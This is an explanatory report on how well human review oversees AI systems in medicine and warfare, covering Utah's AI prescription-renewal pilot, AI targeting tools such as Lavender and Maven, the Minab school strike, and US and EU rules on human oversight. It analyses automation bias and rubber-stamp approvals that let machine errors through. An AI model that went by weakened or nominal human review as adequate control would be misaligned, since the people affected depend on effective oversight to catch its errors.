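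Spot checks in the third stage would find rare errors slowly. If the system issues 2,000 renewals a month and four contain a serious error, a 5% sample of 100 renewals has a 19% chance of including at least one of the four. On average, the reviewer would find the first error after about five and a half months, when the system had made about 22 serious errors, and it would take longer if she sometimes missed errors in the sample. Spot checks would reveal a sudden large failure much sooner. Complaints from patients and pharmacists might also expose a problem before the spot checks did.

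### Testing the machine without a reviewer

IDx-DR, an eye-screening system, became independent of medical review in a different way. It examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage from diabetes that can lead to blindness. Staff at an ordinary clinic take the photographs, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another screening in a year. No doctor has to interpret the images first. The FDA authorised it in 2018 after a trial that tested the software on its own.

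Michael Abràmoff and colleagues reported that trial in 2018. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites and set targets in advance. The software had to identify at least 85% of people with more than mild disease, and it identified 87.2%. It also had to clear at least 82.5% of the others, and it cleared 90.7%.

IDx-DR missed about one in eight people who needed a referral. The investigators could count these misses because a specialist reading centre had independently judged each patient's eyes, using wider photographs and detailed scans that the software did not have. If doctors had looked only at the software's photographs and said whether they agreed with its result, they might have missed some of the same disease.

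Judging a program by how often it agrees with radiologists can also make it look less accurate than it is. In 2022 Oxipit received European certification for ChestLink, software that reports chest X-rays without a radiologist when it finds nothing abnormal. Plesner and colleagues (2023) tested a commercial program for this purpose on X-rays of 1,529 patients in Denmark, with specialist chest radiologists deciding which were abnormal. The program flagged 99.1% of the abnormal X-rays, while the radiologists' original reports had identified 72.3%. For critical findings, the figures were 99.8% and 93.5%. A test that treated the original reports as correct would have counted many of the program's correct results as errors.

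The program cleared only 28% of the normal X-rays, or about 8% of all the X-rays in the study, and would have left the rest to radiologists. A hospital could use it to reduce radiologists' work slightly and still have them look at nearly every abnormal image.

Doctronic's evidence before the launch also measured agreement with doctors. In its proposal to the state, the company cited a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which the software's first diagnosis matched the doctor's in 81% of cases and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Urgent care mostly concerns new complaints, so the study did not test how well the software judges whether a patient should stay on a long-term medication.

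A trial of renewals would be harder to run than one of eye screening, because no reading centre can establish at once whether a renewal was right. Investigators could randomly assign patients to the software or to ordinary care and then compare missed doses, side effects and hospital admissions. They would need about 7,700 patients in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between admission rates of 1% and 1.5%. This difficulty may explain why a pilot starts by measuring agreement, but agreement is not a substitute for measuring patient outcomes.

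### Patients who would otherwise go without

The case for the pilot is that many people run out of medicine because they can't get a renewal in time. The office's memorandum cites an estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and waits for a new appointment can last weeks or months. Doctronic initially charged $4 per renewal and could issue one in minutes. The memorandum also cites an estimate of 125,000 deaths a year in the United States associated with people not taking their medication as prescribed. Faster renewals could prevent only some of these deaths, since people also stop taking medication because of side effects or its price.

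The pilot would remove a doctor's review that may often be nominal already. According to the memorandum, ordinary practices include a doctor covering for a colleague and working through a queue of refill requests with little attention to recent tests, though precise national data are limited. Utah pharmacists can also give an emergency refill, typically for 30 days, without the prescriber's approval. Comparing Doctronic with a doctor who reads the whole file therefore holds it to a standard that some existing care doesn't meet.

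The office does not treat these comparisons as a complete defence. A pharmacist may know the patient and an emergency doctor can examine her, but a program that exchanges text with her can do neither. Changes in test results also matter most in long-term illness.

Nobody yet has the numbers needed to compare the benefits with the risks. Suppose that for every 1,000 renewals, the software prevents 50 gaps in treatment and causes two additional serious errors. It does more good than harm if more than 4% of those gaps would have caused harm as serious as the errors. The share might be below 4% for short gaps in taking a blood pressure drug, and it could be much higher for an epilepsy drug. In its three-month update, the office had no robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later stages.

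A faster renewal may also remove a reason to see a doctor. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary first published in JAMA Health Forum, points out that doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in and check on other problems. According to Managed Healthcare Executive, when Doctronic renews a drug, the renewal goes into the Surescripts database, but the patient's usual doctor does not get an alert. The agreement limits how many times a patient can renew before seeing a clinician, which should prevent some missed visits but not all.

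### The request to suspend the pilot

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board sent a letter asking for the programme to be suspended immediately. They argued that every refill requires a clinical reassessment and that patients could otherwise stay on outdated treatment for months or years (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live.

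The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. The doctor's review is a good answer to concerns about immediate danger, but a poor one to concerns about the later stages, when the plan would remove that safeguard.

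The state later set up a working group with the medical board and removed flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and butalbital, a headache drug, from the list. The May memorandum also proposed that patients on three of the anticlotting drugs answer questions about bleeding before each refill and see a doctor after about 90 days. The office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their health records or have a free video appointment, but it would not require either. A requirement would have excluded some of the people with no regular doctor, whom the pilot was meant to help.

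In July, ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), an Associated Press report, reported that doctors were still reviewing every refill and that the company expected to move to full automation soon. The agreement's first term runs to October 2026, and the office must decide whether to extend it.

Utah has meanwhile approved other uses of AI before publishing evidence on how the first affected patients. Nolla Health's system is allowed to diagnose mild acne and choose a cream for it, though two doctors must at first approve each prescription. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, considers most of Doctronic's drugs low risk but warned in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that approving one use of AI can quickly lead to a much larger role than anyone intended. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports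 that two large health systems had joined the state's programme by October 2026. One was Intermountain, which had limited its own ventilator software to advising clinicians.

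## How much is left for commanders to decide in AI-assisted targeting?

The Israeli and US militaries say that people make the final decisions when AI helps choose targets. But by the time an officer sees a target, software may have found it, collected the evidence against it and ranked it above others. Reporters have described officers who approved such targets within seconds or without knowing why the software had chosen them. Most of these accounts come from anonymous sources, and both militaries have published little that anyone could use to check them.

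An air-defence crew has little time to decide because a missile is approaching. Many targets in an air campaign are buildings that will still be there the next day, so when the people reviewing those targets are short of time, the reason is usually the plan of attack.

### What happens before a commander sees a target

Planners select deliberate targets, such as a naval base, in advance, while dynamic targets appear or move during an operation. US doctrine divides an attack on a dynamic target into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Suppose a drone films a truck that may be carrying a missile launcher. Analysts find the truck in the video, fix its position and identity, and track it as it drives away. In the fourth step, officers choose a weapon, consider the risk to civilians and ask for approval. A crew then engages the truck, and analysts assess the damage.

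Deliberate targets usually go through a slower process. Analysts may build a file over years, and officers and lawyers review it before a commander approves the strike.

Software can now do much of the work in the first four steps. Computer vision programs search drone video for vehicles, and language models summarise documents. Maven, the main US targeting system, can suggest targets, rank them and compare the munitions and fuel needed to attack them, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026).

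In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound in Syria of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. While most of their surveillance was directed at the compound, Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack, according to *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026). The attack killed two men and tore off the right arm of a third, a labourer named Barakat, who said they had been driving home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim of harm.

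The commander could have refused to attack, but might never have considered the vehicle if the software hadn't detected it. What else the commander knew about the vehicle is not public, so the case can't show whether the commander trusted the software too much or would also have attacked if a soldier had spotted the vehicle.

### Gospel and Lavender

Israel's military has used AI to produce targets in Gaza on a much larger scale. One system, the Gospel, marks buildings for attack, and another, Lavender, marks people, according to The Washington Times (2024). The best-known account of Lavender is an April 2024 article by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on interviews with Israeli intelligence officers.

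In the first weeks of the war, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, according to *‘Lavender’*, an article reposted by Jews for Justice for Palestinians. The army let officers use the lists without checking why the software had chosen someone or looking at the raw intelligence. One source normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male, according to an extract published by Longreads (2024).

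The 20-second figure comes from one officer's account of their own practice and is not an average for the army. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* also notes that Israeli procedures seem to differ between sectors and commanders. But the figure gives an idea of how much work such a short check saves. Checking 37,000 names for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. At ten minutes each, it would take 771 shifts.

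Checking that a target is male can catch only one kind of mistake. Abraham's sources reasoned that the armed groups had no women in their ranks, so a woman on the list had to be an error. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reports that his article also put Lavender's error rate at about 10%. At that rate, 100 of every 1,000 marked people would be wrongly marked. If ten of them were women, the check would remove those ten and leave 90 wrongly marked men.

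The Israeli military says the software's output is only advisory and people make the key decisions. Its analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that targets meet the legal definitions, according to a statement quoted by The Conversation. But an Israeli intelligence officer had told Middle East Eye that a human review of every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all".

The military was describing its rules and Abraham's sources were describing practice, so both accounts could be accurate. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) considers the two accounts partly consistent and argues that the important issue is what happens after the machine's initial screening. Collecting data about a person is separate from analysing it, and someone still has to decide whether the data makes that person a lawful target.

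An officer who relies on poor data could follow every rule about civilian casualties and still approve an attack on an occupied building. Human Rights Watch (2024) warns against estimating how many civilians are in an area from the cell towers their phones connect to. The method gives only approximate locations, and in Gaza the war had damaged the phone network and left people without electricity to charge their phones. If a family's phones are dead, their house may look empty to the officer reviewing the strike.

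### Where commanders set the bar

Commanders can influence the result before anyone reviews a name. According to Abraham's sources, Lavender scored people from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants, and the length of the list depended on the minimum score the army chose.

Suppose 1,000 people score above 90 and 5% of them are civilians, while another 3,000 score between 70 and 90 and 30% of those are civilians. Lowering the cutoff from 90 to 70 would raise the number of civilians on the list from 50 to 950. An officer who sees only that Lavender has marked a man cannot tell whether the man scored 95 or 71, and reviewers who spend 20 seconds on each name would probably find few of the 900 added civilians.

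Commanders also decide how many civilian deaths to accept in an attack. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in a Washington Post investigation reprinted by the NZ Herald, said the Israeli military appears to have relaxed this limit during the war. The choice of weapon also matters. Abraham's sources, cited in Fortune (2024), said the army routinely used unguided bombs on low-ranking suspects because it considered these suspects of little value, and that this increased civilian deaths.

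All of these are human decisions, and commanders could make them without AI. But software makes each one apply to many more attacks, because it produces targets much faster. "Once you go automatic, target generation goes crazy," one source told Abraham.

### Maven's longer lists and smaller staff

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Google, the project's first technology partner, withdrew in 2018 after protests, and that the data-analysis company Palantir replaced it. Palantir's Maven Smart System now combines drone video, satellite images, maps and intelligence reports for analysts and commanders. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Corps made the system available to all its commands in October 2026.

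In 2024 Emelia Probasco of CSET reported that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps had used Maven in exercises to match the performance of a 2003 Iraq war targeting cell with about 20 people instead of about 2,000. Exercises are easier than war, and many of the 2,000 probably gathered and passed on information instead of reviewing targets. The corps also wanted to be able to make 1,000 decisions an hour on whether to select or reject a target, which would require each of 20 people to make one every 72 seconds.

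Adding language models has since increased Maven's capacity. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) cites Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about Maven, as saying that it could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added models such as Anthropic's Claude, and 5,000 a day afterwards. The number of strikes has been much lower. Defense officials say they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran, or about 500 a day.

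AI can also shorten a list of potential targets. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, told Bloomberg in 2024 that AI tools had helped it do this in Iraq and Syria, The Washington Times reports.

Manson also describes an army artillery targeter who distrusted the software at first, came to trust it, and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea of why it had flagged each target. The US military maintains that commanders always make the final decision. Manson's account doesn't contradict this, because a commander may have reviewed the targets the targeter accepted, but that commander might have assumed the targeter had already checked them.

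### How many reviewers would 5,000 targets need?

Suppose reviewers spend ten minutes on each target, which might be enough to read a short file and compare two satellite images. Reviewing 5,000 targets a day would then take about 833 hours, or 104 eight-hour shifts. The last column of the table shows how much time each target would get if only 20 people reviewed them in one shift.

| Targets a day | Hours needed at ten minutes each | Eight-hour shifts | Time per target with 20 reviewers |
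|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 83 | 10 | 19 minutes |
| 1,000 | 167 | 21 | 10 minutes |
| 5,000 | 833 | 104 | 2 minutes |

The example is illustrative. The military has not published a standard review time, and a reviewer might dismiss an obviously unsuitable target in seconds but need days for one with conflicting evidence. Officers also may not review every target that Maven can process.

At the average pace of the first four days in Iran, 20 reviewers could have spent almost 20 minutes on each target, so the number of strikes alone doesn't prove that nobody had time to review them. Software may also help reviewers use that time better, since a good summary saves them from searching through hundreds of pages. But if the summary leaves out the one report that contradicts the others, a reviewer may never learn that it exists.

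### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli campaign against Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles struck an elementary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

Other reports give different death tolls. *Do not forget Minab* (Tehran Times) gives a total of 168 and a later count of 156 by the Minab prosecutor, including 120 students. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers were killed, a total of 182, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). In March, an Iranian-American journalist told Fox News that nobody outside the Iranian government had confirmed the toll (*Hegseth announces Pentagon probe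 into deadly strike on Iranian school*).

The school had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite images from 2016 show a fence between the two and a separate entrance for the school, and by 2018 the school had brightly painted walls and a football pitch. The US military still classified the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. One analyst noticed the changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main target database.

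In March, former officials and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti that humans, not AI, were to blame for the strike. The compound was a deliberate target that had probably been on a list for years, and AI mostly helped with unknown or moving targets. They thought AI might have prevented the strike by comparing old and new satellite images or searching the internet for the school. Human reviewers should have looked at the target again in the day or two before the strike. If they had noticed anything odd, they would normally have asked for a computer comparison of the images, but it is unclear whether anyone did.

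Later reports make it harder to treat human error and reliance on AI as competing explanations. In July, three sources told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify outdated intelligence, according to The New Arab. The software used to develop targets had displayed those warnings.

In September, officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told the Los Angeles Times that some Central Command staff had relied too much on the AI in Maven, expecting it to flag old or inconsistent information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

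CNN reported that people went ahead despite warnings from the software, while the Los Angeles Times reported that people expected a warning from Maven and apparently got none. Both accounts could be true if the warnings appeared in a different program or if different people saw them. Adding more warnings would do little for staff who already ignored them, but could help staff who took the absence of a warning from Maven as a sign that the data was current.

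### What investigators have established

A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe US forces had struck the school. It found no evidence of military use of the building, and judged that the failure to verify the target went beyond negligence and amounted to a war crime. The US had relied on intelligence suggesting a senior Iranian commander was present, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*.

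The Pentagon had not released its own findings by mid-October. Its investigators already thought in early March that US forces were probably responsible, according to Stewart and Ali in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*. Officials told the Los Angeles Times in September that the full investigation had been nearly complete for months. Top Pentagon officials planned to hold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

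None of this shows that AI selected the school, misidentified it or caused the strike. The wrong classification was in the military's data before anyone entered the site into Maven. The school was later recommended as a target for the first day. It is unclear from the published accounts whether software or a person recommended it, whether a language model summarised its file, or whether slower planning would have exposed the mistake. The finding that staff relied too much on AI is about how people used Maven, and it comes from anonymous officials describing an unpublished report.

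Since the strike, Palantir has added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that these functions have already caught some anomalies. That supports the argument that AI could help prevent such errors, though a more reliable Maven could also make its users less vigilant.

### Why several reviewers can miss the same mistake

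In the US military, analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and launch crews traditionally each handle a target. If five reviewers each had an independent 50% chance of noticing an error, all five would miss it only about 3% of the time. But if they all rely on one database entry that lists a school as a naval facility, the later reviewers add very little protection. A lawyer may correctly conclude that attacking a naval facility is lawful without ever considering whether attacking the school is.

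Using one system for everything can make this problem worse. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military used to analyse data. Staff no longer have to move information between so many programs, and a correction in one place can reach everyone, but they lose the chance to notice when two programs show conflicting information. Separate systems didn't guarantee that errors would be caught either, since the analyst's 2019 remarks about the school were in one that never updated the target database.

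Specialists in civilian harm could have provided a more independent check, but none of them reviewed the Minab site. They map the civilian surroundings of a target, assess whether civilians are present and look for less dangerous ways to attack. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut their teams by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people across the Pentagon, and Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, according to the Los Angeles Times.

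One person spending ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets would need about 21 working days, while ten people would need just over two. But more staff would not have helped if planners had still excluded them. Officials told the newspaper that there was no review partly because of the cuts and partly because of a decision not to involve the team in planning. They did not know whether the team's checks would have raised doubts about the school.

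The plan also left little time for checking. The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming first attack, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Much of the work of preparing target lists took several minutes with Maven, compared with hours for staff in past conflicts.

Those savings could have gone into better checks. If Central Command had divided 1,000 targets among 21 people, who spent half an hour on each comparing its file with recent images and public information, they would have finished in three eight-hour days. Some checks would have taken much longer, and a delay can deprive an attacker of surprise. But the Minab site had been on file for years, so staff could have checked it well before the attack.

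Commanders also have more reason to notice speed than accuracy. They can immediately count the targets they hit in four days, but investigating a mistaken strike may take months. Cigna's doctors faced a similar imbalance, since their scorecards recorded how fast they cleared cases, while few patients appealed.

War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* argues that Western militaries cannot keep their current standard of human oversight if they select targets at machine speed, and should redesign oversight instead of abandoning it. Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. These warnings are convincing for large numbers of dynamic targets, but a commander can allow more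 time for a building that has stood in the same place for years.

### Could AI still reduce civilian deaths?

Supporters of military AI argue that it can make attacks more accurate and reduce casualties. Albergotti compares it to self-driving cars, which he believes cause far fewer fatal accidents than human drivers even though a single crash can turn the public against them. He acknowledges that automation increases the number of possible strikes and could produce deadly errors on a large scale.

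Targeting software can lead to attacks that would not otherwise have happened, whereas a self-driving car usually replaces a trip that somebody would have made anyway. This difference weakens the comparison between them. Suppose a military makes 100 strikes and 2% of them hit the wrong target. If software halves the error rate but lets the military make 500 strikes, the number of mistaken strikes rises from two to five.

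Shabibi examined Somalia, where the US military introduced Maven in December 2017. He found no evidence that it had reduced civilian harm, and reported that civilian deaths rose afterward. But the Trump administration had loosened the rules for strikes there earlier that year, and the number of strikes rose, so a simple before-and-after comparison can't isolate the software's effect. Researchers would at least need to know which strikes Maven had aided, and the US military classifies even the number of those strikes in Iraq and Syria.

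## What do the rules require of the human role?

US law exempts some medical software from regulation if a clinician can review the basis of its advice. EU law will require makers of high-risk AI to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but doesn't define the phrase, and it barely covers software that only recommends targets. None of these rules sets a minimum share of the machine's errors that the person has to catch.

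### Four conditions for exemption

The FDA's abandoned 1989 draft would have exempted software whenever a competent person could step in. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 set a higher bar. Under the Act, decision-support software is not a medical device, and its maker doesn't need the FDA's permission to sell it, if it meets four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as a stream of sensor readings.
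2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision or offers her recommendations.
4. It enables her to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

The first criterion keeps programs that read mammograms or control insulin pumps under device regulation, however closely a doctor supervises them. A single glucose result in a patient's record counts as medical information, but the readings from a continuous glucose sensor count as a pattern. Software for patients fails the third criterion, so an insulin calculator used at home is a device even though it only gives advice.

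The fourth criterion comes closest to a requirement for effective review. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is nonbinding guidance, recommends that the maker identify the intended users and patients, list the data the program needs, and describe in plain language how the developers built and tested it. The program should also show the doctor relevant facts about her patient and flag any missing data.

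One of the agency's examples is a program that ranks depression treatments by their results in clinical studies. It fails the fourth criterion because the doctor can't open the full study reports and the program doesn't identify the studies that best match her patient. A similar program for chemotherapy drugs meets the criterion because it provides the full reports and identifies the best-matching studies.

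This information helps a doctor most when the fault is in the data, as it often was with the LDS ventilator program, because she can see the inputs and may notice the mistake. Test results are less useful for judging a single case. If a program is wrong for five patients in 100, a doctor who has read its validation study knows the error rate but not which patients the errors will affect.

The criterion also concerns whether doctors can review the software's advice, so the maker keeps its exemption even if a doctor never opens the supporting studies. The guidance says some developers may need to test whether users can review the advice, but it doesn't ask every maker to measure how often doctors reject wrong advice. The FDA does ask for test results from makers of closed-loop devices that rely on the user to step in, although an exempt advisory program may depend on its user even more.

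### What the FDA changed in 2026

On 6 January 2026, the FDA revised its 2022 guidance, which is available as Innolitics' *FDA Guidance Clinical Decision Support Software*. Under the 2022 version, software that gave a ranked list could meet the third criterion, but software that gave a single specific answer failed it, because a doctor is more likely to accept a single answer without considering alternatives than to accept the first item on a list.

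As of 2026, software that gives a single answer still fails the third criterion. But if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules. The software is still legally a device, so the agency could resume enforcement without any action by Congress.

Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) points out that the FDA does not define "clinically appropriate". The software's maker will usually be the first to judge whether a second appropriate option exists, and it has a commercial reason to conclude that none does. One of the FDA's examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic. Specialists can disagree about such choices, as MYCIN's evaluators did.

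There is a reasonable case for the change. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics of the 2022 guidance argued that it imposed conditions with no clear basis in the Act. The old rule was also a weak safeguard, because a maker could satisfy it by adding two options that no doctor would choose. But the 2026 guidance also drops the warning that single answers encourage automation bias, without giving evidence that the warning was wrong.

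The law firms disagree about how much changed. Arnold & Porter call the changes to the third criterion major, while Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the update incremental. Covington says the time limit moved from the third criterion to the fourth.

Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software for urgent decisions failed both the third and fourth criteria. The guidance on the fourth explained that a clinician would be unlikely to have time to review the advice. In 2026 the FDA removed the time limit from the third criterion but kept it in the fourth, and moved its discussion of how much the software automates from the third to the fourth. The 6 January text still contained leftover references to urgent decisions under the third criterion, which the FDA deleted when it reissued the guidance on 29 January. Faruq and Deoras (2026) confirm in their March FDA slides, *Clinical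 Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, that urgency still counts under the fourth criterion.

Software must meet all four criteria to be exempt, so the revision does not widen the exemption for urgent uses. It is a major change for makers of software that gives a single recommendation for a non-urgent decision, but a minor one for most other makers.

According to Mintz's *FDA Flux January 2026 Newsletter* (2026), the new text suggests that makers may not have to disclose proprietary technology to satisfy the fourth criterion, which would be another loosening. The wording supports this reading, since the 2022 guidance asked for a summary of the program's "logic or methods", while the new guidance asks for its "general approach", which could include the logic or methods. The new guidance still states that a doctor will understand a recommendation better if she can see how the program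 applied its logic to her patient.

### One product under both versions

Suppose a program estimates a patient's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke from her weight, smoking history, blood pressure and one blood test. It shows her doctor the figure "18%", the inputs, and a plain account of how the developers tested the program. The FDA uses a very similar program as an example.

The program meets the first two criteria because it uses ordinary medical information and no images or sensor readings. It also appears to meet the fourth, because the doctor has time to review the basis of the estimate. It failed the third in 2022 because the FDA treated a risk score as a specific output, so the maker would have had to follow the device rules. The program still fails that criterion in 2026, but the FDA does not intend to enforce those rules.

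Small changes to the program can lead to a different result.

| Version of the program | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked list of treatments to consider | Not a device | Not a device |
| Ten-year risk score | Device | Device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules |
| Risk score for the next 24 hours | Device | Device, and the rules apply |
| Ten-year score that also uses genetic variants of unproven relevance | Device | Device, and the rules apply |

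The FDA treats the 24-hour score separately, which fits the purpose of the exemption. A doctor can check an input or order another test before she acts on a ten-year risk, but if the program predicts a heart attack within 24 hours, she may have to act before she can do either. Sepsis alerts are devices under both versions for a similar reason.

The table shows only who has to deal with the FDA. The program's legal status is the same whether the doctor who sees "18%" studies the inputs or glances at the number and prescribes a drug.

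### Europe names automation bias

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates high-risk systems, including AI that ranks emergency patients by urgency and AI in many medical devices. Article 14 requires makers to design these systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely.

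Article 14 also names automation bias. A system's design must enable its overseers to remain aware that they may rely too much on its output, especially when it makes recommendations for decisions that people will take. A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

This comes closer to requiring effective review than the Cures Act's fourth criterion does, because it covers the reviewer's skill and authority as well as the information on her screen. But awareness alone is weak protection, since Skitka's students knew that their computer aid could fail and still followed most of its wrong instructions. A hospital could train its staff about automation bias every year without finding out whether they had got better at catching errors.

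The strictest part of Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Before anyone acts on a match, at least two competent people must verify it separately, with some exceptions for police, border and asylum work. Medical recommendations have no such requirement. Both reviewers can still miss the same error if they rely on the same poor photograph, but the second can't simply approve the first's answer.

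The EU AI Act's high-risk rules do not apply yet. The EU delayed them in a law that took effect in July 2026, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

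The Act also excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Article 14 will therefore protect patients ranked by software in an emergency department, but not people whom military software ranks as targets.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It sorts weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). Autonomous weapons include operator-supervised ones, which can engage targets without a person's approval, though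 a person can override them.

Just Security's July 2026 analysis, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, shows that these categories can be difficult to apply. Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly find and track targets and coordinate attacks by themselves, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still decided whether to engage. Commanders could make the same drone an autonomous weapon by changing its settings and orders. The table applies the definitions to some known systems.

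| System | What the person does | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot, semi-automatic mode | Authorises each launch | Semi-autonomous |
| Patriot, automatic mode | Can halt an engagement | Operator-supervised autonomous |
| Altius drone, as described in 2023 | Decides whether to engage each target | Semi-autonomous |
| Russia's V2U drone, as reported | Launches it | Autonomous |
| Maven | Reviews suggested targets | Not a weapon |

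A "specific target group" can also become less specific during an attack. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. At 40 kilometres an hour, each tank could be anywhere within about 13 kilometres of where it was seen, an area of more than 500 square kilometres. If the drones search that area and attack the tanks they find, it is unclear whether these are still the group the operator selected.

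The directive requires designers of both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". CNAS (2023) noted that the 2023 revision left this sentence unchanged and called it a centrepiece of the US position in international talks. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for missing a chance to clarify it, and the Arms Control Association noted the lack of a definition.

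In 2016, US diplomats defended the vagueness by arguing that the right level of judgment depends on the situation, according to Just Security. The argument has some merit, because requiring a person to approve every launch might be sensible for a drone searching a town but not for a ship under heavy missile attack. But a flexible standard can still give examples or explain how to choose the level. If it does neither, an inspector would find it hard to show that a commander had broken it.

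Like the Cures Act's fourth criterion, the sentence requires a design that allows judgment but does not ensure that anyone exercises it well. The systems on the Vincennes and in the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado could both have satisfied that requirement.

Other parts of the directive are more demanding. According to the Department of Defense's summary, a weapon must have "demonstrated appropriate performance" and reliability under realistic conditions. In such a test, testers could plant wrong classifications and count how many the crew stops, although the directive sets no passing rate.

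Senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, and so are operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or ships against sudden or very large attacks. Patriot's automatic mode would normally fall under the second exemption, so the extra approval isn't required for weapons under the kind of supervision that failed when a Patriot battery shot down the F/A-18 in 2003.

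### Why targeting software largely escapes the directive

The Department of Defense directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". Maven only suggests targets, and crews carry out the attacks with separate weapons. A missile fired at a target Maven suggested is subject to the directive, but counts as semi-autonomous because a person selected the target.

Software inside a weapon may find, track and rank possible targets without making the weapon autonomous, provided that an operator keeps control of the selection. The directive therefore focuses on whether an operator selects the target and contains little about the quality of the choice. An artillery targeter who spends an hour on the file and one who clicks "accept" without knowing why the software flagged a building have both selected a target.

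The law of war still applies to both kinds of system. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires people who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its military manual also requires feasible precautions. This duty comes closer to requiring effective review than anything in the directive, because a signature alone doesn't satisfy it. Its weakness is that it requires only what is feasible, and commanders who plan more attacks than their staff have time to review can make a proper check seem impossible.

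Just Security recommends that the Pentagon clarify how Directive 3000.09 applies to AI that advises on targets or plans several steps of an operation. Weaver (2026) reports in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* that President Donald Trump directed the military and national security agencies in June 2026 to adopt AI faster. His memorandum also gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive, and the Pentagon could make the clarification in that update.

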